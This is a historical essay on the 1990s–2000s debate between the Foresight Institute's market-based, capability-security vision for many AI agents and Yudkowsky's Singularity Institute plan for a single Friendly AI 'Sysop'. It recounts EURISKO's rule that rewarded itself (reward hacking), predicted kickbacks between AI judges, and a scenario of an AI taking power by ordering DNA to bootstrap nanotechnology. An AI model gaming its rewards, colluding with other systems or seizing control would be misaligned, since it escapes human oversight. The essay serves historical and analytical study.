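# Many AI agents in check or one Friendly AI: the early debate between the agoric and singleton views of AI risk

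## Who were the two camps, and what did they agree on?

In the 1980s and 1990s a small circle of programmers, engineers and futurists, many of them in California, began to argue about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people, which many of them thought they might live to see. By about 2001 there were two main positions. People around the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology, expected a great many artificial agents with different owners and different goals. They looked to property rights, markets and secure software to stop any one agent from dominating the rest. The founders of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence expected one system to determine the outcome, so they cared most about its values. This report calls the Foresight position "the decentralist view" and the other "the one-system view", though neither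 group used those labels.

The two groups shared mailing lists, conferences and most of their premises. Their disagreement is therefore easier to define than most disagreements about AI, because little of it comes from one side doubting that superhuman machines are possible.

### The people and the institutions

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded Foresight in 1986, according to Foresight Institute's *About us*. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, the book that introduced most readers to molecular nanotechnology, which is manufacturing by tiny machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. A machine able to build almost any structure could also build copies of itself, so a few such machines could quickly become billions. This promised great wealth, but weapons could multiply the same way. Precise control of matter would also yield enormously powerful computers,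 which connected nanotechnology to artificial intelligence.

The computer scientist Mark S. Miller supplied much of the thinking about software. He and Drexler wrote "Markets and computation: Agoric open systems" (1988; listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Eric Drexler*). An agoric system (from the Greek *agora*, marketplace) is software in which programs owned by different parties buy and sell resources and services under enforced property rights.

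Much of the debate took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian and strongly pro-technology group whose leading figure was the philosopher Max More. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) described them as futurists centred in California who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. One of the list's most persistent sceptics about sudden change was Robin Hanson, an economist who held a health policy fellowship at Berkeley in 1998 and later taught at George Mason University. The one-system view relied heavily on the claim that superhuman AI would bring a sudden explosion of growth. Hanson, who was not a spokesman for Foresight, attacked that claim on economic grounds.

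Eliezer Yudkowsky was already on the list at seventeen. In November 1996 he told a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that intelligence-enhancing technologies were far more powerful (*Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, 1996). He kept that ranking. Drexler saw nanotechnology as the main development and AI as a companion to it, whereas Yudkowsky came to see nanotechnology mostly as a danger that AI had to arrive before.

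Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses, who were internet entrepreneurs, provided the money. According to the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's original purpose was to accelerate the development of AI, and it turned towards managing AI's risks from 2005. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

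That is roughly right, but it makes the early Institute sound more careless than it was. Seven months before the founding, Yudkowsky (2000) had argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that building AI quickly was the safer course. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war, and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it came first. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He set 2010 as the target date for AI and preferred 2005, but conceded that these were deadlines and that progress might well be slower. The Institute was also concerned with the machine's values. The first mission it stated to the US tax authorities, which Timelines quotes, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", although the long document that developed this idea, *Creating Friendly AI*, appeared only in 2001.

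### The words they used

The term "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. When Hanson organised a discussion of the idea five years later, Vinge reduced it to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that it would bring forms of progress qualitatively harder to understand than past ones.

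In a letter to a programmers' magazine, which he reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky complained that people now used "Singularity" to mean the rapid pace of change or steeply rising graphs of computing power. He used it only for the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he published on the same day as the *Plan*, defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating such an intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

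The mechanism he relied on came from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives this as the thesis of the "intelligence explosion". An AI undergoes recursive self-improvement when it uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program designed to start out less capable than a human and improve itself in this way.

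"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. In a local takeoff, one project outgrows everyone else. Speed and locality are distinct, though they often appear together in arguments. A fast takeoff could in principle be non-local if the whole economy sped up together and many powers remained, and a slow takeoff could still end with one firm or state far ahead.

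Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the same discussions, introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be an AI or a world government, and it could be good or bad. In a multipolar world, several powers or AI systems coexist and none can overrule the rest. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for people while it improves itself. The difficult part is keeping those goals good, because a program that rewrites its own code might also rewrite whatever made it benevolent.

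### What both camps took for granted

Both camps agreed that superhuman AI was possible. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky pointed out that the case for a Singularity needed only some of a long list of assumptions. Programmers might write an AI that exceeds human intelligence, surgeons or geneticists might improve the brain, or engineers might link it to computer processors. If all of these failed, someone might still run a copy of a human brain on faster hardware. To rule out superhuman intelligence, an opponent would have to rule out every one of these routes. In his reply, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Hanson asked what Yudkowsky meant by "rapidly" and how anyone would measure it, but did not try to rule out superhuman intelligence.

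They also agreed that advanced AI and nanotechnology would arrive close together, because each would hasten the other. Nanotechnology would make computers powerful enough to run minds, and a mind somewhat beyond the human level could solve the remaining design problems and build the first replicator. Yudkowsky thought the laboratory equipment of 1998 would be enough to build it once somebody had done the research. He admitted that he could not visualise nanotechnology and took Drexler's word for what it could do. The two camps' agreement was therefore less independent than it looks, since much of the one-system view's confidence about physical power rested on the engineering claims of Drexler, Foresight's co-founder. Molecular manufacturing as Drexler described it has not arrived, so any argument from 2000 that relies on it now needs a substitute.

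Neither camp thought existing institutions were ready, but they responded differently. Foresight tried to widen the conversation. Its news page carrying *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* also quoted press coverage in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called for considered debate about machines that might replace humanity, and said he was encouraging AI experts to take part in Foresight's work. Yudkowsky, by contrast, hoped in the *Plan* to reach the Singularity without its ever becoming a public issue. He worried that even his own future board of directors might lose their nerve at the last minute and demand unworkable rules for the AI. He called the question of who should decide the machine's goals an engineering question and wanted to leave it to the engineers.

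The last shared premise was that giving up the technology would not work. Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that a country which stopped would only leave the technology to others. Yudkowsky argued on the list in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that some generation would eventually face a choice between Singularity and extinction, so delay would gain little. In the *Plan* he judged a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unlikely in the United States, and he was ready to move the project to Australia or China if laws short of a ban became a nuisance. Years later, in an interview with the journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. He has since changed his mind about what to attempt. Mindplex's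 *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that at a reunion of veterans of the list, he argued for a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply.

Two of the four premises need care when we read the old arguments now, because nanotechnology did not arrive when expected and the most prominent holder of the one-system view no longer considers a halt hopeless.

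### How far the camps overlapped

In August 1998 Hanson announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had asked 34 people for short comments on Vinge's idea, and that anyone on the Extropians list could join the later debate. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists all the invitees, including Drexler, Miller, Gayle Pergamit (who had written a book on nanotechnology with Drexler and Peterson), Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, Minsky, Good, and Nick Szabo, a theorist of digital contracts. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered them, and the open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September.

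An invitation from Hanson shows that he thought someone belonged in the conversation, but it is weaker evidence of what that person believed. Drexler was not among the thirteen who wrote. But when Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person present willing to defend explosive growth, Yudkowsky objected that many others agreed with him, and named Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec as "Strong Singularitarians", people who expected a sudden and drastic change. Hanson asked whether they all meant the same thing by the phrase, and why he could find no coherent published analysis in its favour. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, doubted in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's criteria. He was sure Drexler would want to debate the matter, but thought it might be hard to find a forum Drexler would accept.

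Yudkowsky's classification of Drexler is informative even though it is second-hand. If he was right, the founder of the decentralist camp's main institution expected very fast change and still placed his hopes in many agents, so the camps cannot have disagreed only about speed. Yudkowsky also left open a possibility close to what the decentralists hoped for. In the same message, he listed several outcomes he had no argument against, and one was that game theory might oblige superintelligences to treat humans gently.

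The institutions were close too. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his technical design for an AI in May 2000, in time for Foresight's annual Gathering. While planning his own institute, he looked up the size of Foresight's board and wished he had a detailed history of the organisation to learn from. When the Singularity Institute won tax-exempt status in April 2001, Foresight reported it on its site, introduced Yudkowsky as a Senior Associate (a title the site also gave to the inventor Ray Kurzweil), and reminded readers of a Singularity session at that weekend's Gathering. A decade later, Peterson and Bostrom were both on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, according to the Wikipedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011). Goertzel, who had described the Extropians unflatteringly, became the Institute's director of research in 2007.

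Yudkowsky shared much of the decentralists' distrust of power. The *Plan* proposed to build the AI as open-source software, with contributions from an industry of independent firms, and he wanted the Institute's staff to be free to leave with the code if the board interfered. He wrote that concentrated power does not make its holder safe, because someone else can seize it. Yet the same document defines the goal as the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". He wanted power dispersed among the AI's builders but was content for the AI itself to hold a great deal of it. The plan for dispersed development was dropped within the year. According to a note added after the Institute's founding, a private research team would now design the seed AI, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. By then he was also describing what he called the Sysop Scenario, in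 which a Friendly AI would act as a kind of operating system for the solar system.

### The two questions that divided them

One was the factual question of whether a single project would outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the growth rates behind it in 1998 and returned to it at length in 2008. If the answer is yes, rivals and markets cannot restrain the leader once it has pulled away, and its values will prevail. The decentralist would then have to show that people can stop any project from getting that far ahead.

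The other question was whether many powers would be safer than one. A "no" to the question about growth does not settle it. If every project stays within reach of its competitors, the resulting AI systems might hold one another to agreements that also protect humans, they might fight, or they might deal peacefully among themselves and want nothing that humans can sell. Hanson could therefore be entirely right about takeoff, and the decentralists would still have to explain why humans would fare well.

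## How were markets, property rights and security meant to keep many AI agents in check?

The decentralist view began as a proposal for organising software. In 1988 Miller and Drexler published three papers, in one volume on the "ecology of computation", about how programs with different owners could buy services from one another. They were concerned with theft, fraud and wasted computing power, not the survival of humanity. People around Foresight built on these mechanisms when they argued that many AI agents could hold one another in check, an argument they made again in 2017. Agoric, a software company whose chief scientist is Miller, still presents the three papers as foundational.

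### Property and trade inside a computer

In early programs, any routine could alter any data. As programs grew, one routine would change something that another depended on, and errors multiplied. Programmers responded with encapsulation, in which each part of a program holds its own data and other parts can only send it requests. *Markets and Computation*, the paper that defines agoric systems, likens this to ownership and says that "computer science has reinvented the notion of property rights". The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that people use their knowledge best when the law guarantees each of them a known range of decisions. In the same way, a programmer who knows that no outside code can touch a routine's data can plan on that basis.

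Encapsulation protects what is inside a program, and capability security also limits which other programs it can reach. Program A can get access to program B in only three ways: A's creator already had the access and built it in, another program that has the access passes it on, or A itself created B. A cannot get access by guessing B's address. A word processor in such a system can open the one document that its user hands it, but cannot even try to open anything else on the disk. On most ordinary computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Capability security appeals to people worried about an untrusted AI because the AI can act only on what somebody has given it, so nobody has to predict what it will try to do.

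This guarantee holds only if the layer underneath is also secure. A secure environment built on an insecure operating system can protect the programs inside it from one another, but a program running directly on the operating system can still overwrite everything in the environment. Adding a layer doesn't remove abilities that the system below already has. Security therefore has to extend down to the hardware, and *Markets and Computation* proposes an "opaque box", a sealed computer with sensors that erases its own cryptographic keys if someone tries to open it. In 1988 the box was meant to prevent illegal copying of software. Physical security matters more for AI risk, because an agent that controls the physical machine can break every rule that the machine enforces.

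Once programs have secure boundaries, they can trade. The owners of processor time and storage charge for their use. Each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, and the human user at the end of the chain pays the total.

The argument for this approach is Hayek's argument against central planning. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and no planner can collect it. Prices make collecting it unnecessary, because a producer who checks only that a product sells for more than its inputs cost is already responding to what everyone else wants. Miller and Drexler thought large computer networks were reaching the same point. For example, a program might have to choose between storing a result and recomputing it each time. If the calculation costs 4 units and other programs request the result three times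 a day, storing it saves up to 12 units a day. The program should store the result while storage rents for 10 units a day and delete it when the rent reaches 15, and it needs no information about why the rent rose.

*Markets and Computation* cites laboratory auctions in which people traded abstract tokens and could communicate only through bids and acceptances. They quickly reached the prices that are optimal in economic theory. The researcher Spencer Star got comparable results from software traders using simple decision rules. These results are decent evidence that markets do not need clever participants, but weaker evidence about markets whose participants are far cleverer than the people who wrote the rules.

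### A processor auction with rising bids

A processor runs programs in short slices of time, and a scheduler decides which program runs next. An ordinary scheduler gives every waiting program a turn. This treats the processor as common land, because a program that makes nine copies of itself gets ten turns instead of one and pays nothing extra. Selling each slice to the highest bidder would fix that, but a program can raise its bid only while it is running, so one that keeps losing the auction might never run again.

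In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) proposed auctioning processor time with bids that rise automatically. Before going to sleep, a program places its bid on an "escalator", which raises it at a fixed rate. For each slice of processor time, the auction house runs the highest bidder and charges it the second-highest bid. Under that rule a program gains nothing by guessing what its rivals will offer, so its best bid is what the slice is worth to it. The auction house also caps opening bids. A bid on the fastest escalator eventually climbs past the cap, and after that no newcomer can get ahead of it.

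Suppose seven programs share a processor, and each program's bid returns to zero after it runs. Two programs use an escalator that raises their bids by 5 units per slice, and five use one that raises them by 2. Outstanding bids then grow by a total of 20 units per slice (2 × 5 + 5 × 2). All the money bid is eventually spent on processor time, so the price settles near 20 units a slice. A fast bid takes four slices to reach 20, so each fast program gets a quarter of the processor. A slow bid takes ten, so each slow program gets a tenth. In general, a program whose bids rise at rate *R* when the price is *P* gets a share of about *R*/*P*.

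Suppose one of the fast programs now makes nine copies of itself. The bids grow by 65 units per slice, the price rises to 65, and the ten copies together take about 77 per cent of the processor. They also spend an average of 50 units per slice of elapsed time, up from 5 for the single program. They can keep their share of the processor if they earn enough from customers to cover this, but otherwise they run out of money and stop. The auction prevents an agent from multiplying at everyone else's expense, but a rich agent can still buy almost the whole machine.

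### Rent, and how to make honesty pay

Programs pay rent for storage. A frequently used program pays its rent out of the fees it charges. A program needed only in rare emergencies can charge the programs that rely on it a retainer, as a lawyer might. A program that nobody wants has no income, so it misses its rent and the landlord evicts it.

Drexler and Miller's best example of what this achieves involves three or more companies that do not trust one another. Each company's machine holds one leftover program. Each program refers to the next, and the last refers to the first, but nobody outside the loop uses any of them. On any single machine, the leftover program appears to be needed because another program refers to it. One way to expose the loop is to move all the programs onto one machine, but then one company would have to show its code to another. Rent makes the move unnecessary. Suppose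 three programs hold 90 units between them and each owes 10 units of rent per period. The retainers they charge one another stay within the loop, but 30 units leave it every period, so after three periods they have no money left. No landlord has to find out what the programs were for, which is useful in a rule meant to govern agents too complex to inspect.

Retainers create a free-rider problem. If three clients split a $30 retainer equally, each pays $10. But two of them can route their requests through a middleman who counts as a single client. The middleman then owes $15, so the two pay $7.50 each and the third pays $15. A client could save even more by paying nothing and hoping that the others keep the service running.

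The remedy is to treat the retainer as an investment. The service asks each client how often it expects to call, and divides the retainer in proportion to the answers. Later it adds a surcharge to every use and pays the proceeds back to the clients as dividends. Clients who pay more of the retainer receive more of the dividends, and the surcharge is lower when the total of the estimates is higher. Drexler and Miller plot a case in which the retainer is 10 units, one client will really make five uses, and the other clients will make five between them and say so honestly. Their formulas give these results for three possible answers from the first client:

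| Uses the client reports | Share of retainer | Surcharges on its own five uses | Dividends received | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 (the truth) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 4.44 | 5.56 |

A client pays least by answering truthfully. Clients also gain nothing by splitting into several or merging into one, because their costs depend on actual use. The result depends on the other clients being honest or at least unpredictable. A client that knows in which direction the others' answers are wrong, and how heavily each will use the service, can profit by distorting its own answer. Drexler and Miller expected few clients to know that much, but a superhuman negotiator might.

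### Why traders might outlast predators

Even with good accounting, agents may plunder rather than trade. Miller and Drexler (1988) argued in *Comparative Ecology* that the basic rules of an environment largely determine which they do. They used biology's idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a way of behaving that rivals cannot displace once most of the population has adopted it.

Their simplest example is two tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma. In each move, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single move, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

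Cooperation can earn more than defection when the game lasts 200 moves. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Two Tit for Tat players earn 600 points each. A "con man" that always defects exploits Tit for Tat on the first move, then gets 1 point for each of the remaining 199 moves and finishes with 204. Against a "sucker" that always cooperates, the con man earns 1,000. In a simulation Miller and Drexler ran with these three strategies, con men therefore thrived while there were suckers to exploit, but they drove down the number of suckers and then lost out to Tit for Tat. With the same payoffs, Tit for Tat can even take over a population of con men if it starts with more than about one player in 400, because its players earn so much when they meet each other.

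In nature, an animal can take its food by force, so predators develop better weapons and prey develop better defences, which the paper sums up as "teeth and armor". Plants waste effort this way too. Trees grow huge trunks to reach light that their neighbours would otherwise get. If they cooperated and stayed low, they could store that energy as sugar or starch.

An idealised market forbids seizure, so a program that wants something must offer something in return. A program that gives its goods away loses ground to one that sells them. Cheating is still possible, and cheats do well at first in a new market. Then buyers who check what they are getting prosper and the cheats lose their customers, leaving a population that is "productive and wary". Checking every purchase takes a lot of effort, so Miller and Drexler expected reputation agencies to appear. *Markets and Computation* adds that blacklists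 would fail wherever a cheat can easily take a new name. Programs would instead look for partners with a good record, and a newcomer without one could post a cash bond.

The peaceful result in this argument depends on the ban on seizure, which is assumed from the start. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that they describe markets "omitting certain difficulties", and that physical law is the only fundamental constraint on either real animals or real traders. They also consider the objection that humans, who are animals, created markets without any such ban in physics, and reply that laws, courts and banks made this possible. Inside a computer, encapsulation can replace those institutions. An AI that can hire people, run machinery or reach insecure computers is outside that protection, and whether it trades will depend on whether something can punish it for stealing.

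### The rule that rewarded itself

EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, gave Miller and Drexler a real case of agents exploiting a system from within. It evolved rules of thumb, each with an "interestingness" score that determined how much computing time it received. Some rules created and scored other rules. During one run, a scoring rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of rules already judged interesting, which AI researchers would now call reward hacking.

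Lenat limited the problem by tuning rules by hand and moving some scoring rules to a protected level that evolution could not change. Miller and Drexler thought this gave up too much, because the protected rules could not improve. Banning rules from rewarding themselves would not be enough either. A rule that regularly gets high scores from a particular scoring rule benefits if that scoring rule gains influence. It is therefore likely to evolve a way to pass some of its resources back, so that both prosper without producing anything.

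The proposed remedy was money that no program can create. A ring of rules that only reward one another goes broke, as the loop of leftover programs does, because money can enter the ring only from a paying customer outside it. People at the edge of the system supply the money by paying for results. They do not have to judge the intermediate steps, because programs that invest in other programs will do that for them.

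This is the nearest the 1988 papers come to explaining how human wishes would steer a society of AI agents. It requires that customers can recognise a good result and that humans keep control of most of the money. Miller and Drexler admit that no official could outlaw fraud in general, because that would mean understanding every language in which programs make promises, so buyers would have to catch the fraud they could recognise. In *Markets and Computation*, they also expect programs to hire people for tasks needing human insight, which would make those programs customers with their own preferences. If programs came to do most of the buying, the market would mostly reward serving the programs' goals.

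Theft is the only major abuse that the design itself rules out. *Comparative Ecology* lists the remaining problems as fraud, economic booms and slumps, monopoly, and the provision of public goods such as national defence, which benefit people whether or not they pay. On booms and monopolies, the paper says argument from first principles may be fruitless, and suggests building markets without safeguards and watching what happens. That was sensible advice for allocating computer memory in 1988, but it is poor advice if the monopolist might be an AI that nobody can later remove.

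Democracy looked no easier, because if every program had a vote, programs would copy themselves to get more votes. Miller and Drexler preferred to let programs choose among competing legal systems, and to fall back on the market rules alone if none of these worked.

### A civilisation in a box

The 1988 papers also give an unusual account of superhuman intelligence. *Comparative Ecology* describes a sealed box with a window, through which someone passes in problems and offers rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish can solve a few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, but mostly ignores the rewards. A box with an intelligent person inside does much better, and a box containing a whole industrial civilisation, including Bell Labs, does far better still. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems set from outside, the civilisation is the most intelligent of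 the three.

By this standard, superhuman intelligence has existed for a long time. *Markets and Computation* gives the example of the computer industry, a small part of society whose achievements no individual could match. It adds that such a system typically has no goals of its own, although the people and firms within it have many. Good's intelligence explosion starts from a single machine, whereas Miller and Drexler start from a society that is already more capable than any of its members and that AI programs then join. Their picture doesn't require a single mind to take over or a single set of values to get right.

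The thought experiment shows that great intelligence can exist without a single will. It leaves open whether a system with a single will could be just as capable, because an observer outside the box sees only which problems get solved and can't tell whether it contains a million owners or one owner with a million obedient copies. On this question the papers rely on Hayek's argument that planners cannot gather enough knowledge, so markets work better than planning at large scale.

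Firms complicate this answer, as *Markets and Computation* recognises. The economist Ronald Coase had asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient, since managers inside a firm give orders instead of bargaining. He answered that bargaining has costs, which a firm avoids. *Markets and Computation* therefore predicts that computational markets will contain "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", with competition determining the size of the islands. Human firms stop growing partly because managers lose track of what is happening below them. An AI that could copy itself and share knowledge among the copies might not meet that limit until much later, so a single centrally directed system could take over most of the market.

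### Active shields and the leading force

Drexler had addressed the physical side of the problem two years earlier, in *Engines of Creation*. Encapsulation cannot stop a physical machine that copies itself. A weapon of that kind, or an accident with one, threatens everybody, so protection against it is a public good of the sort that *Comparative Ecology* calls intractable for a market. Miller and Drexler could treat public goods as a minor matter inside computers, but Drexler could not do so for the physical threats in *Engines*.

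The book also gives little reason to expect that power would stay evenly spread. It describes a race to build the first assemblers, Drexler's term for molecular manufacturing machines, and warns that the winning state could produce an overwhelming arsenal before its rivals could respond. Automated engineers, thinking perhaps a million times faster than human ones, would widen the lead.

Drexler was unwilling to trust any single complicated system, including an AI. Engineers often build reliable machines from unreliable parts by using several copies of each part, but identical copies share design mistakes. He therefore favoured systems that different teams had designed in different ways, so that each could catch the others' errors. Applied to AI, this means having several independently built systems examine one another's proposals before anyone acts on them. This check differs from a market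 because the systems work as inspectors for a human client. They must not share flaws, and they must not gain by covering for each other. The kickbacks that Miller and Drexler later predicted for EURISKO's judges show how the second condition could fail.

Drexler proposed active shields to defend against hostile replicators. These would be tiny machines spread through the environment that recognised dangerous replicators and destroyed them, much as white blood cells attack germs. Fixed defences would fail because attackers could keep changing their designs. The shields would also have to be in place before an enemy built the weapons, so Drexler called for a leading force, a group that would reach the technology first and use its lead to build defences rather than conquer others.

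An active shield looks a lot like a central power. It has to operate everywhere, since a replicator needs only one unprotected area to start multiplying. It has to be stronger than anything a rival could build, including a large state. Someone must decide which machines count as dangerous, and that decision has the force of law over everyone's technology. The shield must also act within minutes or hours, too fast for a parliament to discuss each case. Whoever sets its rules is close to being what Bostrom calls a singleton, at least on questions of force, even if markets and private owners run everything else.

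A defender of Drexler can answer that a shield with a narrow, fixed task is much less frightening than a general ruler, and that several parties could share control of it. The Foresight Institute has since moved in that direction, and its chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* includes the heading "Multipolar Active Shields". Several independent shields would still have to recognise one another as harmless. If their owners can enforce a common agreement about that, the agreement is a small world government. Otherwise, each shield has to be ready to fight the others, and security again depends on weapons and defenses.

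### What the argument needs

At least four things must be true for many agents to keep one another in check without a central power. The early texts support some of them much better than others.

1. *Someone or something enforces the rules securely.* The 1988 papers argue for this in detail within computers, through encapsulation, capability security and sealed hardware. They offered designs and arguments, and conceded that nobody had yet built a full agoric system. Outside the computer they rely on existing law, and *Engines of Creation* relies on shields.

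2. *The agents have owners with different ends.* This is an assumption. *Markets and Computation* describes open systems as serving different owners who pursue different goals, and proceeds from there. It also notes that a market can multiply copies of a useful program almost instantly. A market full of copies of one AI would have many participants on paper, but they might share a single aim or a single flaw.

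3. *Power is roughly equal, or at least no agent can overpower all the others together.* This too is an assumption in the 1988 papers, which leave monopoly to experiment and whose processor auction gives most to whoever can pay most. *Engines* comes close to denying it for the period just after the first assembler.

4. *Trade pays better than theft.* Miller and Drexler do argue for this, and within their idealised market the argument works, because theft is impossible there. Elsewhere it depends on the third condition. The Tit for Tat players' 600 points come from 200 moves against an opponent who is still there to hit back. If one player can destroy the other with its first defection, there are no later moves. It collects 5 points instead of 3, along with whatever the loser owned.

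## Why did the Singularity Institute expect one AI to run everything, and what did its critics answer?

Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could destroy its rivals with a first strike. He argued that neither trade nor the threat of revenge would stop superintelligences from attacking each other, so something would have to make attacks impossible. He proposed a single Friendly AI that would control physical matter roughly as an operating system controls a computer's memory. He called it the Sysop, after the system operators who ran shared computers.

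He was defending the idea on the Extropians list by March 2000. Most of his opponents there also expected some kind of superhuman intelligence, so they argued much less about whether a Sysop was possible than about whether anyone should want one.

### A peace treaty between superintelligences

In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened an old argument with a list member who wrote as D. den Otter. Den Otter thought people should build a superhuman AI only as a last resort. He wanted humans to become superintelligent themselves by uploading, which means copying a brain into a computer and running it there. He suggested that a group could upload together and leave for space in separate capsules, and he accepted that they might fight later.

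Yudkowsky replied that an uploaded human would be no easier to trust than an AI. Suppose a thousand people upload. If defence had an absolute advantage over offence, they would all be safe, but Yudkowsky thought this extraordinarily unlikely, given the history of weapons. If offence had the advantage, they would fight until one survivor owned the solar system. Each would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning more matter than anyone could enjoy. "You need a peace treaty," he wrote. He didn't trust humans to judge or enforce it, so he thought the thousand would have to build a machine to do both, and would end up with a Sysop anyway.

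The Sysop would enforce the treaty through what Yudkowsky called the Sysop API. An API (application programming interface) is the fixed set of requests a program can make to the system it runs on. Uploaded people would own matter and do what they liked with it, but only by sending requests through the Sysop, and a request to attack somebody would return an error. "Offense may win over defense in physical reality, but not in software," Yudkowsky wrote. Miller and Drexler had relied on the same advantage of defense in software to rule out theft. Their market needed a machine that no trader controlled, and the Sysop would turn the whole solar system into such a machine.

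Den Otter preferred mutually assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that had restrained the nuclear powers. Yudkowsky answered that it would fail for nanotechnology and superintelligences, because the side that struck first would benefit and nothing would push such an extreme situation back towards balance.

Yudkowsky then tried to settle the dispute with two numbers. He wrote that a Sysop had at least a 30 per cent chance of working, whereas a person who uploaded alongside a thousand rivals had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. He asked the list to forget instincts and emotions and just say which number was larger. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said that the 0.1 per cent followed from symmetry, since there were a thousand contenders and one winner, and that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". Three days later he defended a range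 of 10 to 70 per cent. He argued that going above 70 would mean ignoring how much was unknowable, as well as the puzzle of why we see no sign of older civilisations in the sky. Going below 10 would mean claiming to know for certain that stable goals were impossible or that some outside force would override them, and he thought nobody could claim that.

I don't think either number is sound enough to support his argument. Not knowing whether a machine can be built doesn't justify giving the first attempt a one-in-ten chance of working, because many separate things may all have to go right. The 0.1 per cent figure assumes that exactly one of the thousand contenders survives, which is what he was trying to show. If they had an even chance of reaching a stable truce, each would have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving, which is better than one in ten.

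He also compared the options by how much matter each might provide. A Sysop offered a 10 to 70 per cent chance of 10^47 particles to compute with, and uploading offered at most a 0.1 per cent chance of 10^56. On average, fighting would yield up to 10^53 particles, over a million times more than the Sysop. So the treaty appeals only to someone who values the extra matter very little. Most humans do, but a mind that wanted as much matter as possible would rather fight.

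### The Transition Guide and the Sysop Scenario

In March 2000 Yudkowsky still described an AI's motives as a coin flip. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover an objectively correct morality, and he offered the Sysop's instructions as a default in case it found none. A year later he had a plan for designing the motives. On 18 April, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that a side paper he had started in September had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the technical design it came from. The Institute published the paper as *Creating Friendly AI*.

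He hoped for a "Transition Guide", a Friendly AI intelligent enough to affect the world in ways that no group of humans could. He thought it could gain physical power quickly by solving the problem of how a chain of amino acids folds into a working protein, which would let it design proteins that assemble other things. It could order the DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, and it would have nanotechnology as soon as the order came back. The Guide would have to decide how much of the future it should determine, including whether to take such power at all.

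Yudkowsky predicted that a Friendly AI would take power and become the Sysop, a single operating system for the solar system and later for all of human space. It would build nanotechnology by the fastest route, spread tiny machines across the Earth, and let everyone choose between uploading, with a share of the solar system, and staying on Earth unchanged. People could still form communities with their own customs within this system, but they couldn't attack their neighbours or create a conscious being to abuse it.

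Yudkowsky contrasted this picture with *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most of humanity lives as software in independent computer cities called polises. The polises live in peace, and Yudkowsky thought the novel didn't explain why. His two arguments cover the two possible outcomes of the contest between weapons and defences.

If weapons beat defences, a world of independent superintelligences lasts only until one of them attacks. *Creating Friendly AI* describes fifteen new AIs appearing in sequence. Twelve are good, two are evil but keep to themselves, and the last is an aggressor that consumes everyone not already protected by an existing superintelligence. The paper compares the eventual arrival of an aggressor to reaching the ace of spades by turning over card after card.

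If defence is stronger than offence, no polis can conquer another, but nobody can force their way into one either. Somebody could create trillions of conscious beings inside a sealed polis and torture them, and nobody else in the solar system could stop it. In 2000 he had called a lasting advantage for defence extraordinarily unlikely. Now he said that either offence or defence could have the advantage at the limit of technology, so he needed an argument for both cases.

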